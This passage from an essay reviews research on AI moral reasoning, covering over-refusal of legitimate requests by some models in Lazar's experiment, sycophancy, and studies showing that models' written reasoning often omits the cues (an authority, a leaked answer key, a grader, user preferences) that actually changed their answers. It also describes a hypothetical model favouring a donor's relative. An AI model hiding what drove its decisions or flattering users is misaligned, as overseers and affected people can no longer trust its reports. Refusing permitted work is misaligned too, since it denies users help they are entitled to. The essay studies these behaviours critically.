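| Replies that accepted the user's questionable framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Fables for which it chose the right moral from five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became less sensitive to the order of the options, which many researchers treat as a sign of sound judgement, but its judgements did not improve. It remained about as sycophantic as before, siding with whichever party to a quarrel was narrating. It accepted users' assumptions a little more often and did slightly worse at understanding fables. Consistent verdicts can also come from bias, as they would in a committee that always favoured the richer patient, whichever file it read first.

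The training mainly changed how the model wrote. On its second pass through the dilemmas, it used "must" and "should" more often than on its first, and "because", "though" and "even if" less often. A reward for good arguments had produced answers that sounded firmer and gave less space to reasons and concessions. This fits the earlier evidence that people's approval is a doubtful measure of how good a justification is, since the model had learned to produce answers favoured by a judge whose taste resembled theirs.

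The experiment does not show that good reasoning is useless for reaching good verdicts. In training, the model only had to argue well for whichever theory it was given, and never had to find the right answer, so it practised reasoning like Haidt's lawyer rather than his judge. Rewarding it also for getting the facts right, or for changing its mind when the other side had the better case, might have had a different effect. The researchers trained only one small model, once for each of two versions of the method, though the pattern appeared in both. Choosing the moral of a fable is also quite different from deciding what to do.

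Giving the original model four well-chosen examples in the prompt made it more consistent than the training did. Only 2.1% of its verdicts changed with the order, and its sycophancy fell to 26.8%, but it accepted the user's framing in 29% of replies. MINT's review reports a similarly mixed result from 2023. Asking models to reason step by step lowered their accuracy on a set of moral questions by 4%, while asking them to imagine how things might have been different raised it by 9% to 16%. Evidently, the kind of reasoning matters, and more reasoning does not always help.

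### Training on reasons

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic makes a different case for training on reasons. The company wants Claude to understand why it should behave in certain ways, so the document explains its principles and tries to justify even its few firm rules. One of its arguments is that a rule taught without reasons could affect how a model behaves in other situations. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help when someone raised an emotional topic, even when this would not help them, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person, and act that way elsewhere.

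In the table of invented numbers, ninety-five of the old kidney cases fit both the rule "choose whoever needs it most" and the rule "choose whoever has waited longest". A model trained only on the verdicts may therefore learn the wrong rule. Telling it that need is the reason removes the ambiguity. Schauer saw the generality of reasons as a burden for judges, but that generality is what makes reasons useful for training a model.

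Evidence that this works is harder to find. Lazar suspects that Anthropic's approach explains much of Claude's success as an agent. He also describes an experiment in which users asked models for help getting round unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules, and also made requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds of request at nearly the same rate, while xAI's Grok helped with most of both. Claude distinguished between them better, as one would expect of a model that had learned what rules are for, and Lazar blames the GPT models' behaviour on OpenAI's more rule-bound specification. But Google's Gemini also did noticeably better than GPT and Grok, and Google has not published how it trains Gemini. The four companies' models differ in so many ways that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of giving reasons.

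De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues cite *MoralReason*, a 2026 paper by Zhiyu An and Wan Du, to support the claim that models trained only on final decisions tend to make brittle judgements. They add that earlier attempts to reward moral reasoning, including *MoralReason*, had to rely on keywords and fixed rules to recognize such reasoning. A model could presumably learn to earn the reward by supplying the keywords.

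A cleaner test would train three copies of the same model on the hundred kidney cases. The first copy would see only the right choices. The second would also read that A's need was greater, and the third would also read an equally long passage that gave no reason. All three would then judge cases in which need and waiting time conflict. If the second copy did better than the third, the difference would be due to the reasons rather than the extra text.

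The researchers should also observe what the models do when given a task. Lazar distinguishes between recognizing reasons, which nearly all these tests measure, and acting on them. He remarks that people who want to behave better do not usually think a doctorate in moral philosophy is the most direct route. A model could explain perfectly why need comes first and still move the donor's relative up the list when running the hospital's scheduling system with instructions to keep major donors happy. Allen, Varner and Zinser wanted their questioners to compare actions for much the same reason.

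## Whether a machine's stated reasons are the ones that moved it

Suppose the hospital's language model recommends A and writes that A's need is more urgent. That is a good reason, but the model may have picked A because the file mentions the family's donations. Computer scientists use the term *faithfulness* for how closely a system's stated reasons match what produced its output. Faithfulness matters mainly for the fifth question, how the model will judge the next case, but also for the fourth, because B may want to challenge the real basis of the decision.

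### How a model comes to give a reason

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates the probability of every possible next token from all the text so far, including its own output. It produces both the verdict "A" and the sentence about urgency this way, and nothing in the process requires it to examine how it arrived at "A" before it writes the explanation.

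If the model gives its verdict first, the sentence about urgency comes too late to influence it. The information about A's need may have influenced the verdict, but so may anything else in the file. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. These models calculate the answer from both the file and the reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the verdict, but it doesn't have to.

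*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) gives evidence that models sometimes settle on an answer before writing out their reasoning. The researchers could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. They then altered this activity to steer the model to a wrong answer. The model sometimes supported that answer with false premises, and sometimes with true premises from which it did not follow. People in the Swedish park similarly defended answers they had never given.

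A model's written reasoning sometimes affects its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task well, and other evidence that models often keep reasoning long after their answer is fixed. A model that multiplies two long numbers may have to write down the intermediate results. It can probably choose between two patients without writing anything, so its written reasoning may more often make no difference in moral cases.

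A fluent justification shows that a model can produce the right sort of reason, but it is weak evidence that this reason influenced the verdict. Models learn from huge amounts of text in which people defend their verdicts with respectable reasons, and developers then train them to give answers that people rate highly. A model trained this way is likely to cite urgency and years of life whatever led it to choose A, because people justify such choices in those terms.

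### Planting a cue

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding something to the question whose influence they can detect:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, they conclude that the cue influenced it.
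4. They check whether the model's reasoning mentions the cue.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the cue.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the history of testing whether a model's explanation mentions a cue that changed its answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced the test and found that cues such as an authority's suggested answer changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Those models are now obsolete. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the answers the cue influenced, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so an explanation's apparent thoroughness was not evidence that it was honest.

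Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available. The models answered 498 questions with and without cues that pointed to a wrong answer, and switched to that answer 10,276 times. Their reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also varied with the kind of cue.

| What the cue told the model | Share of influenced answers that acknowledged it |
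|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These rates are much higher than those Chen and colleagues found. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 74.8% here and 39% in the earlier study. But the two studies are hard to compare, because Young used more explicit cues and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed. Marking the same 10,276 answers in a different way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. A single faithfulness rate is therefore little use for judging a model without the wording of the cues and the rules for marking.

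A user may see less than the researchers did. By a rougher keyword count, the models acknowledged the cue in about 87.5% of their reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning but never in its answers. If the hospital sends B the final answer as a letter, B will not see what the reasoning might have revealed. With many commercial models the hospital could not see it either, because companies tend to release generated summaries instead of the reasoning, as Chiu and colleagues note.

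These tests use artificial cues, such as leaked answer keys, that real patients' files do not contain. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, came closer to ordinary use. They gave 15 models questions on which people differ, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of what the user would like to hear. For example, the user might be liberal or conservative, or utilitarian or deontological. The evidence was either in the user's message or in material that a software tool had fetched, such as old emails. It either summarized the user's outlook or left the model to infer it. The researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the user's outlook.

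All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in a message, and less often when they had to infer the outlook. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling the models to name the source of all relevant information narrowed this gap for seven of them and widened it for four. So if the hospital's model searched old emails and found that the director was anxious to please A's family, its reasoning would probably be less likely to show that this mattered than if the director had said so in the question.

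Some of the apparent concealment may be coincidence. Each question had two sides, and the answers matched the user's outlook only 43% to 58% of the time, depending on the condition. Some answers would have matched without the cue, and in those cases the model had no influence to report. Coincidences would also make up a larger share of the matches where the cue had less effect, which could explain part of the difference between message and tool.

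Evidence from models' internal activity makes it harder to attribute the whole problem to measurement. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained simple detectors on the internal activity of models that had received a cue. Before a model had written any reasoning, the detectors could predict whether it would follow the cue and rationalize its answer, and they did as well as another language model that read the complete reasoning. Detectors applied after the reasoning did better than that language model. The models' internal states evidently contained information about the cue's influence that the text did not make clear.

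### Reasons and choices in moral dilemmas

Most cue tests use questions with a correct answer. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, instead used moral dilemmas to examine whether models' choices fit their stated reasons. They collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six dilemmas, including Kohlberg's story of Heinz, and used other language models to assign each response to one of Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. Eighty-six percent of the responses were at the two highest stages, where people appeal to rights and universal principles. The researchers estimate that only about 20% of human adults reason at those stages, and that half are at stage 4, which stresses law and social order.

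For most models, the reasoning and the choices were broadly related. But some models gave high-stage arguments for choices that Kasat and colleagues associate with lower stages, a mismatch they call *moral decoupling*. It was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large models trained for reasoning. The researchers suspect that training has taught the models to sound like mature moral reasoners without teaching them to reason that way, and call this "moral ventriloquism".

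The study probably did not measure a mismatch between the models' reasons and their choices. Each of Kohlberg's stages can support either choice in the Heinz case, so neither choice belongs to a particular stage. To show that a choice contradicts a reason, researchers would have to examine what the particular argument implies. Kasat and colleagues also criticise the models for reasoning at the same stage in every dilemma, regardless of the differences between them. But in their own results, the models nearly always broke the rule in the trolley case and nearly always followed it in a case about a doctor telling the truth, so the models' choices did depend on something in the stories.

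The numbers are also unreliable. The models that did the scoring were trained in much the same way as the models under test, and may likewise treat high-minded language as good reasoning. No human checked the scores. The human percentages are approximate, and one source for them is the Moral Machine project, which asked people whom a self-driving car should save and did not assign them to Kohlberg's stages. The 86% is uncertain too, because elsewhere in the paper only two of the 13 models produce any stage 4 responses, about 11% each, which would put the share at the top two stages nearer 98%.

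The paper also reports inconsistent figures for how far the models differ from people, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The text gives an average of 0.71 and one figure caption puts every model above 0.60, but another caption gives a range of about 0.20 to 0.76. The pooled percentages give roughly 0.36 by the standard formula, or 0.60 with the square root that some researchers take, so the paper may mix two versions of the measure. The study supports the modest claim that models talk about dilemmas in elevated terms much more often than most people do, but it offers little evidence about what produced the models' choices.

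Even if a model's reasoning influences its choice, it can be hard to say which reason decided the case. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three models reason about moral questions in four steps, and used another model to judge how far each step relied on each of five moral theories. The leading theory changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time, and only 16% to 18% of responses kept the same one throughout. A response might begin with a duty of confidentiality, move on to what a good doctor would do, and end by weighing harms and benefits.

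These changes need not be a sign of confusion. Human annotators thought nearly all the changes they examined made sense, and in a related experiment models answered more accurately when they could combine theories (60.8%) than when they had to use one (53.4%). The leading theory in a step most often received only about 35 of the 100 available points, so a small shift in emphasis could count as a change. But a reader who wants to know why the model chose A would learn only that it mentioned several considerations favouring A.

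### When the verdict changes and the facts do not

If a model's verdict depends on how someone tells the story, the reasons in its explanation cannot be the whole basis of the verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested for this dependence with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models from 2024 and 2025 decided whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, then judged again with the post or the instructions changed.

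| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| An added remark, such as "everyone says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| The narrator's point of view, or the forum's usual phrasing | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
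| No instructions or list of verdicts, only the story | 55.0% |

When only trivial details changed, the models' verdicts varied about as much as their ordinary inconsistency would predict. Some of the other changes could reasonably affect a verdict. An added remark may be evidence about the quarrel, and telling the story in the third person can make someone's intentions look different. The 55% figure is probably too high, because another model inferred the verdicts from open-ended advice, and two people who checked a sample gave the same label only about two-thirds of the time. A change of verdict is much harder to defend when it happens because the same instructions appeared in a different place.

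One post shows how a model's explanation can omit what changed its verdict. A man had questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine often left her severely anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and all three blamed him. The explanations they quote fault him for overstepping, judging her and failing to respect her autonomy, but he had done the same in the original post. The quoted passages do not mention his confidence, the only change, though it may have made him seem more overbearing.

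Asking for the explanation first changed nearly three times as many verdicts as asking again did. It also made the models more likely to blame both parties or neither. Writing out reasons therefore seems to affect models' verdicts, as searching for reasons seems to affect people's. This doesn't show that the verdicts improved, because there was no answer key to check them against.

Models trained to reason at length were not much steadier, and changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed. Of 9,831 pieces of reasoning from three of these models, 46% included some rechecking, such as a second look at the facts or at another interpretation. Verdicts were less stable when models rechecked more. When a model rechecked under all three versions of the instructions, its verdicts agreed across them 38% of the time, compared with 76% when it never rechecked. The most likely explanation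 is that close cases cause both rechecking and unstable verdicts, because a story that made one model recheck usually made the others recheck too. A hospital could use rechecking as a warning that a case is close and needs a human decision, but should not treat it as proof that the model reasoned carefully.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the explanations are rationalizations of whatever verdict the model has reached. They may be right about the man with the tea. In general, though, an explanation that changes along with the verdict is also what one would expect if the model had come to rely on different considerations. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a test of whether the stated reason makes a difference, such as rewriting the story so that he respects her choice and seeing whether the models still blame him.

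### Trusting decisions that nobody can explain

Given such results, it might be better to stop asking models for their real reasons. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue for this, and kidney allocation is one of their main examples. Their argument has six steps:

1. People can trust something without understanding how it works.
2. Understanding how something works does not guarantee trust.
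3. An explanation of a decision ought to give the motivating reasons, those that actually led to it.
4. For complex AI systems nobody can supply these, and the usual methods of explanation only rationalize the decision afterwards.
5. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can find and assess without knowing how the system reached its decision.
6. So if a system is reliable and its decisions can be justified, people can trust it even if they cannot explain it.

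To support the first step, Babic and colleagues point out that doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. People trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that regulate medicines. For the second, they imagine an algorithm for allocating organs that is simple, transparent and otherwise fair, but lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Nobody who sees how it works will trust it.

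The fourth step concerns methods such as LIME, which fits a simple formula to a complex system's behaviour around a single case. A rejected loan applicant might learn from the formula that a higher income would have changed the result. But the formula for the next applicant could be quite different, because each formula approximates the system only near one case. Babic and colleagues think that people who discover this will trust the system even less than if they had received no explanation.

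Their model for the fifth step is the appeal judge, who asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not investigate what really moved her. Similarly, Tom, a patient low on the kidney list, needs to know how his need, chance of success and expected years of life compare with those of other patients, and that his race did not count against him. The authors doubt that moral reasoning can be left to machines, so they think people should work out this justification.

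Much of the argument is right. A perfect account of the calculations behind Tom's place would not show that the place was fair, and a patient who asks "why not me?" often wants to know whether the decision was right. The argument requires reliability as well as justification, so it does not support trusting a system just because someone can defend its latest verdict.

The red sports car example better supports the case for transparency. Patients distrust that algorithm only because they can see its rule. If the rule were hidden in a black box, most of the decisions would still be easy to justify by need and expected benefit, and nobody would have any reason to look for the rule. Transparency did not produce trust here because the system did not deserve it, and finding that out is one of the main reasons to want an explanation.

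The example of Tom has a similar problem. Babic and colleagues imagine that he is one of 50 young, healthy Black patients, all ranked below 50 older White patients in poor health. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify this, though they allow that a fair random process might. But the White patients are sicker, so ranking by urgency could have produced the same list as ranking by race. To tell Tom that his race did not count against him, the hospital has to know something about what the system based its ranking on.

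### The next case and the losing party

A good justification for one verdict does not show how the system will reach the next. In the hypothetical hospital whose model follows waiting time, medical need could justify 95 of the 100 old verdicts. The model looked reliable until the hospital changed the point at which it put people on the list. Babic and colleagues could answer that the model was never reliable, but nobody could have learned this by justifying its verdicts one by one. Paracetamol is a safer case because the trials tested it on people much like those who now take it. A model may be used on new kinds of case, and the hospital needs to know which changes will matter.

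Researchers can test a model's stated reasons without understanding its inner workings. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) treats an explanation as a claim about what would happen if the input were different. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a short piece of computer code did in 26 of 30 attempts. The researchers replaced the names "max" and "min" in the code with "a" and "b", without changing what the code did, and the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts. The misleading names had evidently caused most of the errors. An automated system carries out such investigations for a dollar or two each.

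The same researchers tried to predict the results of such changes with three tools that read a model's internal activity. None did better than reading the conversation. This supports Babic and colleagues' pessimism about looking inside the black box, but it also shows that they leave out a useful option. The hospital can find out whether a verdict depends on the donations by deleting them from the file and running the model again. This test doesn't fully explain the model, but it reveals more than a justification of the verdict would.

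The other objection concerns the fourth question, what the hospital owes to B. Suppose the model marked B down because B's address is in a poor district, and the staff then wrote to B that A's need was more urgent. If A's need really is much greater, B has no claim to the kidney but may still object to the use of the address. In a close case, good reasons could support either choice, and B could lose the kidney because of the address. If the hospital only has to find an acceptable justification, it could defend either choice, and B would spend the appeal arguing about urgency when the real reason was the address.

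Babic and colleagues offer a partial answer by asking that justifications cover the pattern of decisions as well as single cases, so a hospital that kept turning down patients from poor districts would have to account for it. They also value justifications as a check on power and a sign of respect for the people who lose. But it takes many cases to reveal a pattern, and B has only one letter. This is why the European right to an explanation covers the procedure "actually applied" to a person's data. The analogy with appeal courts is also weaker than it looks, because an appeal judge reviews reasons given by the judge who made the decision, while the hospital's staff would be supplying reasons for a decision made by something else.

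How much this matters depends on whether anyone can act on the answer. A patient with a headache has little use for the chemistry of paracetamol. B could act on knowing that the address counted, even if no one could explain how the model came to give it weight.

### Whether machines face a higher standard

The trolley experiments and the survey in the Swedish park showed that people often cannot report what produced their own moral verdicts. Babic and colleagues call the human mind a black box too, and cite research suggesting that people overestimate how well they understand human decisions compared with those of algorithms. It would be odd to replace a model with a person because of a failing they share.

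None of these studies gave people and models the same test, so it is too early to say which group reports its reasons more faithfully. Most of the rates for models come from exam questions with an obvious cue, and most of the human evidence comes from invented dilemmas and a conjuring trick. A fair comparison would give committee members and models the same patients' files, some with a note about donations, and check how often each mentioned the note when it changed their choice.

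Babic and colleagues think that people ask for a machine's motives out of a habit formed with other people. People want to know each other's motives so that they can decide whom to trust next time, but machines do not have readily discernible motives and are "only useful or not useful". They add that even with people, justification is usually what matters, since a parent who asks why a child threw a rock at a window does not want to hear how the child moved his arm. That is true, but the parent may well want to know whether he was angry with the neighbour or trying to hit a can. His motive is neither a description of his movements nor a justification, and it would help the parent guess what he will do tomorrow. Even if a model has no such motives, its verdicts can depend on one feature of a file and not another, and the hospital wants to know which feature so that it can predict the model's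 later verdicts.

There are also reasons to hold a machine to a higher standard than a person. One committee member's prejudice affects the cases she sees, and her colleagues may outvote her. If many hospitals use the same model, a single hidden dependence can skew decisions about thousands of patients in the same direction. The committee member's colleagues have also watched her argue and change her mind for years, which helps them judge how far to believe her reasons.

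A stricter standard for models would be unfair if it demanded a kind of self-knowledge that people lack. It is easier to defend if it demands more testing, because models are much easier to test than people. The hospital could run the same two files through the model a hundred times, with the donation sometimes in A's file, sometimes in B's and sometimes in neither. It couldn't test a committee this way, because the members would remember the patients by the second meeting.
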